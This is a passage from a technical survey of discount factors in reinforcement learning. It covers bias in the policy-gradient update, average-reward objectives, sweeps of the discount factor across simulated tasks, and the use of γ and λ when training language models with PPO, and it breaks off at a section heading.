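Their example has two states. In the first, the agent continues with probability p₁ or stops. If it continues, it collects a reward of 1 in the second state with probability p₂. A separate parameter controls each probability. The total reward is p₁p₂ and the discounted return is γp₁p₂. Writing p₁′ and p₂′ for the derivatives with respect to the two parameters, the usual update is

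(γ · p₁′ · p₂, p₁ · p₂′).

The true discounted gradient has a factor γ in both components, and the gradient of the total reward has no such factor. The order of differentiation doesn't matter for a smooth function, so if the usual update were a gradient, the derivative of its first component with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of its second component with respect to the first. These derivatives are γp₁′p₂′ and p₁′p₂′, which differ whenever γ is below 1, so the usual update is not a gradient.

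In this task the flaw does no harm, because both components still have the right sign. A direction can improve an objective without being its gradient. So Nota and Thomas constructed a second task, in which the update leads to the worst possible policy. The agent makes two choices, and the second also determines a final reward:

| Action | First choice | Second choice | Final reward |
|---|---|---|---|
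| a₁ | +1 | −2 | +100 |
| a₂ | −1 | +2 | −100 |

A single parameter sets the probability p of choosing a₁ in every state. With γ = 0, the discounted return includes only the first reward and equals 2p − 1. The expected total reward is 198p − 99. Both are highest when the agent always chooses a₁.

The discounted gradient is 2p(1−p) and the gradient of the total reward is 198p(1−p), so following either one raises p. The usual update adds 2p(1−p) from the first choice and −4p(1−p) from the second, because at γ = 0 the critic's value for the second choice includes only its immediate reward. The sum is −2p(1−p), which lowers p at every step. Even with exact values and no noise, the policy's discounted return approaches −1 and its total reward approaches −99, the minimum for each.

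A discount factor of 0 is extreme, but Nota and Thomas state that similar failures occur at 0.99 or higher in longer tasks. Their example can be extended to show this, with 100 steps between the two choices and another 500 before the final reward. At γ = 0.99, the discounted gradient is then about 1.02 · p(1−p), and the gradient of the total reward is still 198 · p(1−p). The usual update is about −0.69 · p(1−p), which again has the wrong sign for both objectives.

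The failure depends on the shared parameter. When each state has its own parameters, changing a state's weight changes how fast its parameters move, but not their direction. *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proves that the usual update then converges to the optimal discounted value. The proof assumes that values are exact, that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, and that the agent either always finishes its episodes or keeps revisiting every state. This result removes the concern about γ^t for small tasks, but the update still converges to the discounted optimum, so any horizon error remains.

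They also calculated the speed. When each state has a single best action, the loss that remains late in training under the usual update, divided by the loss under the exact one, approaches the average over states of

d_γ(s) / d(s).

Here d_γ(s) is the state's share of the discounted weight under the optimal policy, and d(s) is its share of the agent's actual visits. If two states each have half of the discounted weight but the agent spends 90 per cent of its time in one, the ratio is 2.8. Other distributions give a ratio below 1, so leaving out γ^t can also speed up learning.

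Neural networks share parameters between states, so this proof doesn't cover them. For smooth policies of any form, Wang and colleagues bound the difference between the usual direction and the exact one by a constant times 1−γ. The constant can be large. In episodic tasks, their bound on the difference between the two state distributions is 2L(1−γ), where L is an upper bound on the expected episode length. The difference can't exceed 2, so the bound is informative only if the effective horizon is longer than L. With episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99, the bound is 20.

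They also show that, for a smooth objective, the usual update repeatedly reaches policies where the true gradient is small. This guarantees little about how good those policies are, because a bad policy can also have a small gradient. In Nota and Thomas's second task, for example, the true gradient shrinks to zero as the agent approaches the worst policy.

### Average reward from discounted values

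In a task that never ends, the usual update has a close relation to average reward. Let d(s) be the fraction of time that the agent spends in state s in the long run. If the agent's state at one step has this distribution, its state at the next step has it too. The expected reward is therefore the gain g at every step, and the discounted sum is g + γg + γ²g + … = g/(1−γ). So

Σ_s d(s) · V_γ(s) = g / (1−γ).

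Naik and colleagues use this identity to argue that a policy that maximises the discounted value averaged over the states it visits also maximises the average reward, whatever γ is. The same holds for any weighting of future rewards, as long as the weights don't depend on the state and have a finite sum.

The printer and mail loops show how this fits with horizon error. At γ = 0.8, the printer loop has a slightly higher discounted value at the point where the agent chooses. But the discounted value averaged over all positions in each loop is 5 for the printer and 10 for the mail, the same ratio as their average rewards of 1 and 2. An algorithm such as Q-learning compares values only at the point of choice, so the identity does not help it.

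A policy-gradient method could use it by taking the gradient of both sides:

∇g = (1−γ) · Σ_s d(s) · ∇V_γ(s) + (1−γ) · Σ_s ∇d(s) · V_γ(s).

The first term is the usual update. The gradient of a state's value equals the effect of changing the action there plus γ times the expected gradient at the next state. If the current state is drawn from d, the next state also has distribution d. The average gradient A therefore satisfies A = U + γA, where U is the average effect of changing the current action, so (1−γ)A = U. The actor computes U when it combines undiscounted state frequencies with a discounted critic.

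The second term is the error in the usual update, and it comes from the way a change of policy alters how often the agent visits each state. In the expansion of V_γ(s) around γ = 1, the large first part, g/(1−γ), cancels if the gain is the same from every starting state, because the frequencies always add up to 1. The second part, b(s), remains, so the error is roughly

(1−γ) · Σ_s ∇d(s) · b(s).

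As γ approaches 1, the error in the gradient therefore shrinks in proportion to 1−γ. Baxter and Bartlett established this approach in 2001 with a discounted estimate of the average-reward gradient. The estimate's bias falls and its variance grows as γ approaches 1. The formula is also consistent with Kakade's result that discounting distorts average reward less when a task mixes fast, because the values b(s) then differ little. The error disappears if the policy has no effect on the state frequencies, the strong condition under which Thomas had linked the usual update to average reward.

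In the loop example, suppose the agent currently chooses each loop half the time, and a single parameter controls that probability. The table compares the usual update with the true gradient of the average reward. The last column gives the variance of one sampled return if every reward also has independent noise with variance 1.

| γ | Usual update as a share of the true gradient | Noise variance of a return |
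|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.4% | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 29% | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 50 |
| 0.999 | 99% | 500 |

At γ = 0.8, the update moves the policy very slightly in the wrong direction, towards the printer. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the shortfall in the gradient from about 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but increases the noise variance tenfold. A gradient that is too small but has the right sign does little harm when there is only one decision, but when many decisions share parameters, errors of different sizes in different states can also change the gradient's direction.

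### Does discounting define an optimisation problem?

Naik and colleagues have a more fundamental objection to discounting in tasks that never end. An optimisation problem needs a set of candidates and a single number for the quality of each, but the usual definition of a discounted-optimal policy doesn't provide that number. It requires the policy to have the highest value in every state. Comparing values state by state orders policies only partially, because one policy may be better in some states and worse in others.

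The mismatch between the two discount factors is harmless when the agent uses a table that can hold any policy, because some policy is always best in every state. With function approximation, the agent may be unable to represent that policy, and the policies it can represent may not include one that does at least as well as the others in every state.

Suppose a task alternates between two states, X and Y, which look identical to the agent. Action a earns 1 in X and nothing in Y. Action b earns 1.1 in Y and nothing in X. An agent that could tell the states apart would take a in X and b in Y. This agent must use the same action, or the same probabilities, in both. The values at γ = 0.9 are:

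| Policy | Value from X | Value from Y | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0.50 |
| Always b | 5.21 | 5.79 | 0.55 |

Neither policy is better in both states. The same is true of any two mixtures of a and b, so the partial order doesn't rank any available policy above another. Average reward does rank them, and always choosing b is best.

One can make all policies comparable by fixing a distribution of starting states and averaging the discounted values over it, which gives each policy a single score. This score is the objective J_γ, and the policy gradient theorem gives its gradient. Naik and colleagues accept that one could use such a score, but they think it gives too much weight to the agent's early experience. In a continuing task, the agent may never return to its starting states, and the states it reaches later may be nothing like them.

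In the X and Y task, if the agent always starts in X, a gets the best score because its first reward arrives one step sooner. Choosing a, however, permanently gives up 9 per cent of the average reward. The example shows that a starting distribution does turn discounted control into an optimisation problem, so the title of Naik and colleagues' paper, *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, is too strong without the qualification "in its usual formulation". It also shows that a well-defined score can still be the wrong one to optimise.

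A score could instead weight each state by how often the policy visits it, but by the identity this ranks policies by their average reward, whatever the value of γ. It could also use a different, fixed weighting. The designer then has to give the agent this weighting as extra information, and in effect judges the agent on a different task with different starting states.

The objection from Naik and colleagues doesn't apply when the discounting is inherent to the task. If γ reflects a risk of shutdown, early states should get extra weight because the agent may not reach the later ones. The objection also doesn't apply to episodic tasks, where they regard the total reward per episode as the natural objective. Their argument is strongest for artificial discounting in a continuing task with a restricted policy class.

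### Why a discounted critic helps

Zhang and colleagues trained PPO on simulated robots with γ_A set to 1 and γ_C between 0.95 and 1. Episodes ended after at most 1,000 steps, and each learning curve averaged 30 runs. The best γ_C was always below 1, and γ_C = 1 usually reduced performance, even though a critic with γ_C below 1 introduces an error when the true objective is the total reward.

Lower variance seems to be only part of the reason that setting the critic's discount factor, γ_C, below 1 helps. PPO normally trains its critic on returns that add up rewards over the rest of the episode, and discounting reduces the noise from later rewards. Zhang and colleagues reduced this noise in another way, training the critic by one-step bootstrapping so that each target contained only the next reward and the estimate for the next state. With γ_C = 1, this version beat ordinary PPO on four tasks,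 so variance does matter. But even with one-step bootstrapping, a γ_C below 1 worked better than 1.

They then reduced the noise further by sampling several extra actions in each state and averaging the resulting targets. At γ_C = 0.99 the extra samples did almost no harm, but at γ_C = 1 they significantly reduced performance on four of six tasks. The critic had never trained on the extra next states, so its estimates there depended on how well it generalised. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a critic with a longer horizon generalises worse, perhaps because the network has more trouble finding suitable internal features.

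The most informative test removed the discount. The critic predicted the sum of the next H rewards, for different values of H. In one design, the network learned only the horizons from 1 to H, and the best H was usually shorter than the full episode. In the other, the network always learned all horizons from 1 to 1,024, and the agent used only the prediction for H. The full horizon was then almost always among the best.

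A shorter sum of rewards also tends to vary less, so the first design alone could not rule out variance. The second design is a useful control. A shorter horizon would reduce the variance of the prediction there too, but it brought no similar benefit. The two designs differ in what the shared layers of the network have to represent. This makes difficulty in learning features a credible second reason for the success of discounted critics, alongside variance. (A lower γ can also act as regularisation, which is a separate effect.)

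The paper includes a small noise-free calculation of how closely a linear function of random features can match the true values of 100 states, with only 30 features per state. The average relative error grew with γ, but the paper doesn't claim that a higher γ always makes features harder to learn.

### Restoring the missing weight

When the true objective is discounted, the simplest correction is to restore the missing γ^t factor in the policy gradient. Zhang and colleagues did this in a version of PPO called DisPPO and compared it with ordinary PPO by discounted return on 12 combinations of robot and discount factor. Ordinary PPO, which omits γ^t, did better on 8 of the 12.

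A third version, AuxPPO, tested the hypothesis that the late steps of an episode help the network learn features, even though they hardly count towards the score. Its network had two outputs trained on the same data. The first controlled the robot and was trained with weight γ^t, while the second was trained with weight 1−γ^t. Late steps could therefore affect the robot's behaviour mainly through the layers that both outputs shared. AuxPPO improved on DisPPO on all 8 of those tasks and roughly matched ordinary PPO on 5 of them.

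In another set of tasks, designed so that late steps would mislead the agent, every reward changed sign once γ^t fell below 0.05 (after 59 steps at γ = 0.95). Ordinary PPO now did much worse than both DisPPO and AuxPPO on 10 of 12 tasks. So leaving out γ^t helps when late experience resembles early experience, as it mostly does in ordinary benchmarks, but can hurt badly when it doesn't.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar comparison on two small grid tasks and on Acrobot, where the agent must swing a two-part arm up to a target height. At the lower discount factors they tested, the uncorrected method could learn faster, though the corrected method sometimes improved faster at first on one grid task. As γ approached 1, the two methods generally became more alike.

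The weight γ^t also makes the late data in a batch almost worthless. Wang and colleagues describe a correction for continuing tasks by Che and colleagues (2023), which replaces γ^t with a factor that depends on the state. A small additional network learns this factor by regression from states and the times at which the agent visited them. For example, if a state turns up equally often at step 10 and at step 200, the weights at γ = 0.99 are 0.90 and 0.13, and the averaged factor is 0.52 for both visits. The averaged factor has lower variance than the individual weights, but errors in the additional network also affect the update. A method by Tosatto and colleagues (2022) avoids reweighting by learning another function, the gradient of the action values, which also has to be accurate.

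All of these corrections aim at the discounted objective. If the designer really wants total reward, restoring γ^t makes the update consistent with the wrong goal. Tang and colleagues start from the other end and correct discounted values towards a higher discount factor γ′. They use the relation

V_γ′(s₀) = V_γ(s₀) + (γ′−γ) · E[ V_γ(s₁) + γ′·V_γ(s₂) + γ′²·V_γ(s₃) + … ].

For γ′ = 1 and a task that ends, the right-hand side is the total reward. As with average reward, its gradient has one part from the changing values and another from the changing state frequencies. The usual update is only the first part, so Tang and colleagues call it a partial gradient of the total reward. This helps explain why the update often works, but it can still fail. In Nota and Thomas's second task, the decisive reward of ±100 contributes only to the second part, which the update omits.

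The sum above still contains γ′. Repeated substitution turns it into a Taylor expansion, a series of corrections that needs only values at the lower discount factor. After K corrections, the remaining error is at most

((γ′−γ)/(1−γ))^(K+1) · r_max/(1−γ′).

For γ = 0.99 and γ′ = 0.999, the fraction is 0.9. With a constant reward of 1 per step, V_γ is 100 and V_γ′ is 1,000. The first correction raises the estimate from 100 to 190, and it takes 43 corrections to come within 1 per cent of V_γ′. Each correction also adds sampling noise, so when Tang and colleagues estimated values from samples in a random 10-state task, an intermediate K was best, and the best K was lower when the original values were noisier.

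They tested two uses of the expansion in PPO on simulated robots and scored the total reward over 1,000 steps, with five runs per method. In the first, they mixed a small share of the K = 1 estimate into the ordinary action values. This generally learned faster, reached a higher final reward or varied less between runs than PPO at γ = 0.99. Raising γ to 0.999 instead generally made PPO worse. The gain depended on tuning the share carefully, and 0.01 worked best. They had tuned the learning rate for ordinary PPO and kept it the same throughout.

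The second use changed only the weights on the actor's updates. The expansion gives the update at step t the weight

Σ_(k=0…K) C(t, k) · (γ′−γ)^k · γ^(t−k),

where C(t, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from t. With K = 0 this is γ^t, and as K grows it approaches γ′^t. Tang and colleagues chose K = 100 and γ′ = 0.999, so the weight fell slowly from 1 to about 0.37 by the end of the episode. This generally did better than the constant weight of ordinary PPO. They suggest that late updates deserve less weight because the evaluation stops at step 1,000. Adding the time step to the agent's observations, another way of dealing with the cut-off, also improved on ordinary PPO in general but was unstable on some tasks.

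## Experiments that vary the discount factor in simulated tasks

The simplest experiment is a sweep, in which researchers train the same learner on the same task with several values of the training discount factor γ and score each resulting policy by the true objective. The results are easiest to interpret in small tasks, where researchers can work out what a perfect learner would do at each γ.

### A grid and its threshold

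Dewanto and Gallagher ran Q-learning on GridNav-25, an open grid in which the agent has to reach a goal square. By their naming rule, the grid is 25 by 25. The reward is 1 for stepping onto the goal and −1 for every other move. A move can slip, leaving the agent in place or sending it in another direction. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to a starting square and begins again, so the natural objective is average reward.

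With γ below about 0.83, the learner settled on policies that earned less than the best possible average. With higher values it reached the best average, but took longer as γ approached 1. Part of the delay arises because the Bellman update shrinks the error more slowly when γ is higher. The update is guaranteed to cut the error to 1 per cent of its initial value after 25 updates at γ = 0.83, but only after 459 at γ = 0.99. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore recommend a discount factor near the threshold rather than one as close to 1 as possible.

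They read the value of 0.83 off the learning curves and treat it as the lowest γ at which the discounted optimum is the right policy. The rewards suggest a different explanation. In a task that never ends, adding 1 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. After that shift, the grid gives a reward of 2 for reaching the goal, 1 for the return to the start and 0 for any other move. If moves never slipped, the shortest route would be optimal at every γ above 0, so there would be no horizon error. Slips complicate this a little. Both objectives still favour heading for the goal, but discounting gives extra weight to the chance of an early arrival, while average reward depends on the mean arrival time.

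The poor policies at low γ probably come mostly from estimation error. At γ = 0.5, a payment of 2 that arrives 40 steps later adds about two trillionths to an action's value. Q-learning with a constant learning rate can hardly detect so small an amount among random slips. If this is right, 0.83 is where this learner began to succeed, and a learner with less noisy estimates could have succeeded at a lower γ.

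Dewanto and Gallagher studied three other families of tasks: a queueing problem, a chain of states and a torus (a grid whose edges join up). The threshold changed with the number of states or with a constant in the reward function, in no simple pattern. A discount factor tuned on one task may therefore be wrong for a slightly larger version of it.

### Maps of the objective

A second experiment in the same paper involves no learning. Dewanto and Gallagher described the policy in each of three small tasks with only two parameters and coloured a map by the score at each pair of values. One map shows the average reward, and the others show (1−γ) · V_γ from a fixed starting state for several values of γ. Multiplying by 1−γ puts the discounted value on the same scale as a reward per step.

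Once the discount factor γ reaches about the threshold, the map looks like the one for average reward, with its highest point in the same place. If γ is far below the threshold, the highest point is elsewhere, so even an optimiser that finds the exact maximum returns the wrong parameters.

At a low γ, the parameters that maximise average reward can be a local but not global maximum of the discounted objective. A gradient method that starts nearby may stop there and return the policy the designer wanted. A more thorough optimiser would move on to a higher maximum and score worse on average reward, the true objective.

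The maps show which point is best, but not how much an agent loses by choosing another. Each map's colour scale runs from the worst to the best deterministic policy under that map's criterion. The maps also cover only part of the parameter space. On the torus, the highest average reward on the map is 0.208, about 7 per cent below the best possible 0.224.

### A planner that looks ten steps ahead

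In *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) tested an agent that had a perfect model of its task. At every step, the agent could choose between an immediate reward of 4 and a walk that gives 1,000 on its sixth step and nothing before. Over 200 steps, an agent that always walks collects 33,000 points, while one that always took the immediate reward collected 792.

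Lamont and colleagues varied γ from 0.1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The agent always took the immediate reward at 0.4 and below, and always walked at 0.6 and above. At 0.5, it wavered between the two. They suggest that the options were almost equally good at 0.5, so small errors in the agent's search determined which one it chose.

The stated rewards don't bear this out. Taking 4 points forever is worth 4/(1−γ), and walking forever is worth 1000γ⁵/(1−γ⁶). The two are equal at γ ≈ 0.36:

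| γ | Immediate reward | Walking | Optimal choice | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.7 | 2.4 | immediate reward | immediate reward |
| 0.4 | 6.7 | 10.3 | walk | immediate reward |
| 0.5 | 8.0 | 31.7 | walk | wavered |
| 0.6 | 10.0 | 81.6 | walk | walked |

With γ at 0.4, the agent made the wrong choice by its own discounted objective, and at 0.5 it chose inconsistently even though walking was worth four times as much. The likely cause is its search method, a version of UCT, which samples possible futures. After the first step of the walk, a random continuation completes the other five steps only once in 32 tries on average. Early samples therefore make the immediate reward look better, and when γ is low, the rare successes add too little to the estimated value of walking to correct this.

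The agent also looked only ten steps ahead. This cutoff does not move the switching point, because the large reward falls within the ten steps and the remaining four steps are worth the same either way. But it limits what the test can show about high discount factors, such as γ = 0.99, where the effective horizon is 100 steps. If the walk had taken 11 steps, no discount factor would have led the agent to the large reward.

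Lamont and colleagues also tried hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward t steps ahead by 1/(1+κt). With κ = 1.8, the agent planned at every step to take 4 points now and start walking at the next step, so it never started. Hyperbolic discounting is known to cause such procrastination, because the relative weights of two future rewards change as they get closer. But in this case setting off at once was worth about 100 and waiting one step about 89, so search error may again have played a part.

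### Tuning an evolutionary algorithm

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) reports an unusually complete sweep of discount factors for learners with neural networks. The learner controls an evolutionary algorithm that looks for a hidden string of n bits by testing variations on its best guess. In each round, the learner chooses how many variations to test. The true objective is to find the string with as few tests as possible, and early and late tests count equally.

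The basic reward for each round is the number of additional correct bits minus the number of tests. Every policy that finds the string gains the same total number of correct bits, so the undiscounted sum of rewards ranks these policies by their number of tests. Training with γ = 1 therefore has no horizon error. With γ = 0.99 the effective horizon is 100 rounds, while a good policy derived from theory takes about 67 rounds for 50 bits and about 150 for 100 bits.

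Nguyen and colleagues trained two common algorithms, PPO and DDQN, ten times per setting. DDQN is a variant of DQN that uses a second copy of the network to reduce overestimated values. They also tried two changes to the reward, dividing it by n and reward shifting, which adds a negative constant in every round to encourage exploration. The table shows the number of tests per bit (lower is better) for n = 300, the largest problem in the sweep. The theory-based policy needs 6.30 and a nearly optimal one needs 5.75.

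| γ | DDQN, basic reward | DDQN, reward divided by n | DDQN, shifted reward | PPO, reward divided by n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.21 | 7.92 | 7.26 | 8.12 |
| 0.99 | 8.62 | 6.17 | 5.99 | 8.04 |
| 0.995 | 7.20 | 6.80 | 6.19 | 7.84 |
| 0.9998 | 6.13 | 6.18 | 6.37 | 8.08 |
| 1 | 6.03 | 6.10 | 6.28 | 8.19 |

With the basic reward, DDQN beat the theory-based policy only at the two highest discount factors, as one would expect if the horizon had been too short at the lower values. With the shifted reward, a discount factor of 0.99 worked best, and higher values did slightly worse. PPO did badly at every discount factor.

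These are the scores of the best policies found during training, so they don't show whether the learner kept those policies. Nguyen and colleagues therefore also measured how far the learning curve was from the theory-based policy throughout training. The shifted reward with γ = 0.99 did best on this measure at every problem size. They conclude that a larger γ covers the long horizon but makes learning less stable. Their figures support the claim about stability only for the shifted reward. With the basic reward and n = 100, the average distance fell from 4.3 at γ = 0.99 to about 1 at γ = 1, so learning became more reliable overall.

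Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the shifted reward may have behaved differently because it destabilised the network. A constant b added in every round can change a value by up to b/(1−γ), which becomes very large as γ approaches 1. But they found that the network's updates were similarly large for every γ from 0.99 upwards, so this doesn't explain why one value of γ worked better than the others.

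The shift also changes the objective by subtracting reward in every round, while the true objective counts only tests. For 100 bits, a shift of −3 over 150 rounds subtracts 450 points, not much less than the 593 tests that the theory-based policy needs. This rewards an undiscounted learner for using fewer rounds with more tests in each. A lower γ weakens this effect because most of the later penalties fall outside the horizon. So γ = 1 no longer matches the true objective once the reward includes the shift, which may explain some of the decline.

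For PPO, the main suspected problem is high variance. Nguyen and colleagues found that the variance of returns under the theory-based policy stayed around 20 at γ = 0.99 but grew steeply with episode length at γ = 1. Reducing the variance with PPO's own settings did not help. A week-long automatic search over seven settings, including γ, selected γ = 0.986. The tuned settings made training steadier but did not produce better policies for the larger problems.

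### Servicing machine parts

Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat (2026), in *Planning or Learning*, studied a maintenance task where the consequences of a decision come much later. Six bearings wear out after 515 to 2,803 steps, and one crew can service one bearing per step. A service costs 25 and makes the bearing as good as new. Each working bearing costs 1 per step to run. A bearing that fails incurs a one-off penalty, then stays out of use and costs nothing more. The true objective is the total cost over 8,000 steps.

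A DQN agent trained with γ = 0.99 serviced almost nothing, and for all but the highest penalty, all six bearings failed in every run. Raising γ to 0.999 hardly changed this:

| Penalty per failure | DQN, γ = 0.99 | DQN, γ = 0.999 | Planner that never allows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8,134 | 8,134 | 49,176 |
| 1,000 | 13,534 | 13,534 | 49,176 |
| 5,000 | 37,534 | 37,534 | 49,176 |
| 10,000 | 66,856 | 66,795 | 49,176 |

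Lee and colleagues suggest that the discount factor does not match the life of the bearings. Failures come hundreds or thousands of steps after the start, so their discounted cost is negligible next to the immediate cost of a service. They call this a plausible heuristic explanation, not a proof, and list other possible causes, such as the exploration schedule and errors in the network's estimates.

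The costs in the task point to those other causes. Without any service, the six bearings run for 7,534 steps in total before they fail, so the total cost is 7,534 plus six penalties. For every penalty up to 5,000, this is the *lowest* possible cost. Even the longest-lived bearing would cost more to keep running until the end than to lose. In these cases the agent had found the best policy for the true objective, and a higher γ had nothing to correct. (The cost model counts the expense of running a bearing but not the value of its work, which is why failures look so cheap.)

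The agent lost by letting bearings fail only at a penalty of 10,000, and discounting does not explain that loss either. With γ = 0.99, the penalty counts for only about 57 at the start of a 515-step life, but the agent can wait to service the bearing until it is about to fail, when the penalty counts almost in full. Servicing it then costs 25, plus about 99 in discounted future running costs. A perfect learner with γ = 0.99 would therefore service the bearings at every penalty in the table except 100.

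With γ = 0.999, future running costs total about 1,000 after discounting, so servicing a bearing is worthwhile only if the penalty is somewhat higher than that. In this task, raising γ makes a perfect learner less likely to service a bearing. The DQN agent failed to optimise its own discounted objective, which happened to give it the best true score for penalties of 1,000 and 5,000.

Exploration may have caused the failure. At the end of its schedule, the agent still took a random action on 5 per cent of steps, and six of the seven actions service a bearing. If it chose evenly among the seven, each bearing got an accidental service about every 140 steps. An agent that otherwise serviced nothing would then see roughly one failure per episode in training, compared with six when it acted without exploring, so it would have little opportunity to learn the consequences of neglect. PPO, trained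 with the same γ of 0.99, averaged only 1.2 failures at the highest penalty and a total cost of 54,780, so the discount factor alone did not prevent the agents from learning to service bearings.

### Results from larger tasks

NetHack, a dungeon game that can last for many thousands of moves, is a harder test of long horizons. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026), PPO agents trained for 8 billion steps scored higher as γ rose to 0.9995, an effective horizon of 2,000 steps, but their performance collapsed at higher values. The rise suggests that distant rewards matter in this game, while the collapse is probably a learning failure, since the true objective doesn't require a short horizon. Another agent chose among learned behaviours instead of single moves, and its score hardly changed with the discount factor of its top level. Even with that factor close to 0.99, it did better than PPO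 at 0.9995, so a long horizon was not the only way to get a high score.

Low discount factors can also make training unstable. In a sweep of discount factors in *Adaptive Grid Refinement for Optimal Feedback Control* (2026), PPO earned its highest average reward at γ = 0.9, but training at that value was unstable. Lower discount factors made learning faster, but the agents showed signs of forgetting what they had learned. In *Acceleration of crystal structure relaxation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent moves atoms step by step towards a stable arrangement, and SAC worked best with the smallest γ tested. The paper's explanation is that the immediate outcome of a move, though slightly noisy, is already a good guide.

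The choice of γ can also determine whether one method looks better than another. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compares a planner that considers only reward with one that also values information. In two tasks where the agent must make several observations before it can act well, the planners behaved identically at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the one that values information had a higher success rate, by 7 percentage points in one task and 22 in the other.

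### What a sweep changes besides the objective

Sweeping γ identifies the value that gives the best result for a given learner, settings and amount of training, but it doesn't by itself show why that value is best. In Tetris, for example, the low γ performed best because it reduced estimation error, not because it suited the true objective.

One reason a lower γ can score higher is that it generally needs fewer training steps. Researchers usually give every γ the same number of steps, so an experiment that stops early can favor a lower γ that would score worse after longer training. In that case, the gap between the learning curves should narrow as training continues, whereas a loss from horizon error would remain.

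Changing γ also changes the scale of the values. If rewards are steady, values are a hundred times larger at γ = 0.999 than at γ = 0.9. Errors in the network's estimates can grow by a similar factor and make its updates larger, so a learning rate that suits one γ can be too high for another. Fixed limits on update size and fixed exploration bonuses also have different effects at different scales. Researchers can partly correct for this by multiplying the rewards by 1−γ, but retuning the other settings for each γ is safer.

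Stability also depends on γ, because bootstrapping updates value estimates using other estimates, which lets errors accumulate over the effective horizon. When performance collapses at a high γ, as in NetHack, this feedback may be the cause, and a more stable algorithm might benefit from the same γ.

In some algorithms, γ also determines the training data. One method for reaching distant goals learns from pairs of earlier and later states, and γ sets how far apart the two typically are. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) raised this method's γ from 0.99 to as high as 0.999, but it still did worse than the paper's own method on long tasks. One possible reason is that training on more distant states made it harder for the network to distinguish near goals from far ones. *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*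 (2026) reports a similar complication in its sweep, where γ = 0.995 corresponds to an average gap of 200 steps between sampled states, as long as the recorded episodes in some of the mazes. The end of the recording cut many of the gaps short, so part of the drop in performance at higher γ may come from the sampling.

The unit of time that a discount factor applies to can differ between experiments. The best discount factor in *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) was only 0.4, but it applied to high-level decisions, each setting a subgoal that takes the agent many movements to reach. If one decision covered 50 movements, 0.4 per decision would correspond to about 0.98 per movement.

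The range of discount factors tested also matters, because the best policy can change and then change back as γ rises. In a two-branch task from *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one policy is best at both very small and very large discount factors and another is best in between, so a sweep that tested only the extremes would miss the second policy.

In a small enough task, researchers can separate horizon error from learning failures by computing the exact optimum for each γ. In larger tasks, they can score each trained policy under the true objective and every discount factor in the sweep. If another policy scores better under the γ a learner trained with, the learner has not found the optimum for that γ. In the maintenance task, with a penalty of 10,000 and γ = 0.99, never servicing a bearing has a discounted cost of about 662 from the start, compared with about 600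 for servicing each one just before it fails. The agent therefore failed at the objective it was given, so its poor result is not evidence that the objective was wrong.

An experiment could also help decide why the CoastRunners boat circled instead of finishing the race. OpenAI blamed the reward function, while Denis conjectured, without testing it, that the cause was a low γ. If the boat finished the race at a higher γ with the same rewards, that would support Denis. But if circling earns more points than finishing even without discounting, a perfect learner would keep circling at γ = 1, and only a different reward function would stop it.

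## Discounting in the training of language and diffusion models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reinforcement learning treats each token as an action, and the prompt plus all the tokens so far as the state. Each action adds a token to the state, so the transitions are deterministic. The episode ends when the model produces a special end-of-answer token, and in most setups the only reward comes at that point. For a mathematics problem, a program might compare the answer with the known solution and give a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise.

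*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) points out that with this reward, the undiscounted return averaged over all questions is the model's accuracy. Answers have a maximum length, so the sum of rewards stays finite without discounting. If accuracy is the true objective, then training with γ = 1 has no horizon error. Any lower γ makes the value of a correct answer depend on its length. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens is worth about 0.00004 instead of 1.

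According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount factor γ to 1, and researchers rarely try other values. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* by Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) and *VAPO* (2025), both technical reports from ByteDance, call γ = 1 common practice and omit γ from most of their formulas.

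### The difference between γ and λ

Rewards can still fade with distance when γ is 1, because PPO has a second parameter that shrinks them. PPO needs to know each action's advantage, which is how much better the action was than the policy's average in that state. It usually estimates this by generalised advantage estimation (GAE). Write V for the critic's predictions and δ_t = r_t + γV(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t) for the critic's one-step error. The estimate is

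δ_t + (γλ)·δ_(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ_(t+2) + …

These weights depend only on the product of γ and λ, so the two are easy to confuse, but their effects differ when the critic is exact. Each later δ then averages zero, so the estimate is correct on average for every λ. But it is correct for the objective that γ defines, so an exact critic cannot remove the horizon error of a low γ. λ divides the weight between observed rewards and the critic's predictions. With λ = 1 the estimate uses all the observed rewards, and with λ = 0 it uses one-step bootstrapping.

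With γ = 1 and λ = 0.95, a final reward has a direct weight of 0.95^100, or about 0.006, at a token 100 positions earlier. The other 0.994 falls on the critic's predictions at the positions in between. Nothing is lost if the critic is exact, because its predictions already account for the final reward, but an inaccurate critic adds its own errors to the token's training signal.

The critic has the same difficulty if it learns from targets built with λ = 0.95. Each target is mostly a mixture of the critic's own predictions at later positions, on average about 20 tokens ahead. Even if the critic fits every set of targets perfectly, information about the reward moves back only about 20 tokens per round, so it takes around 500 rounds to reach the start of a 10,000-token answer. With λ = 1, the target at every position is the final reward.

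### The collapse of PPO in long reasoning

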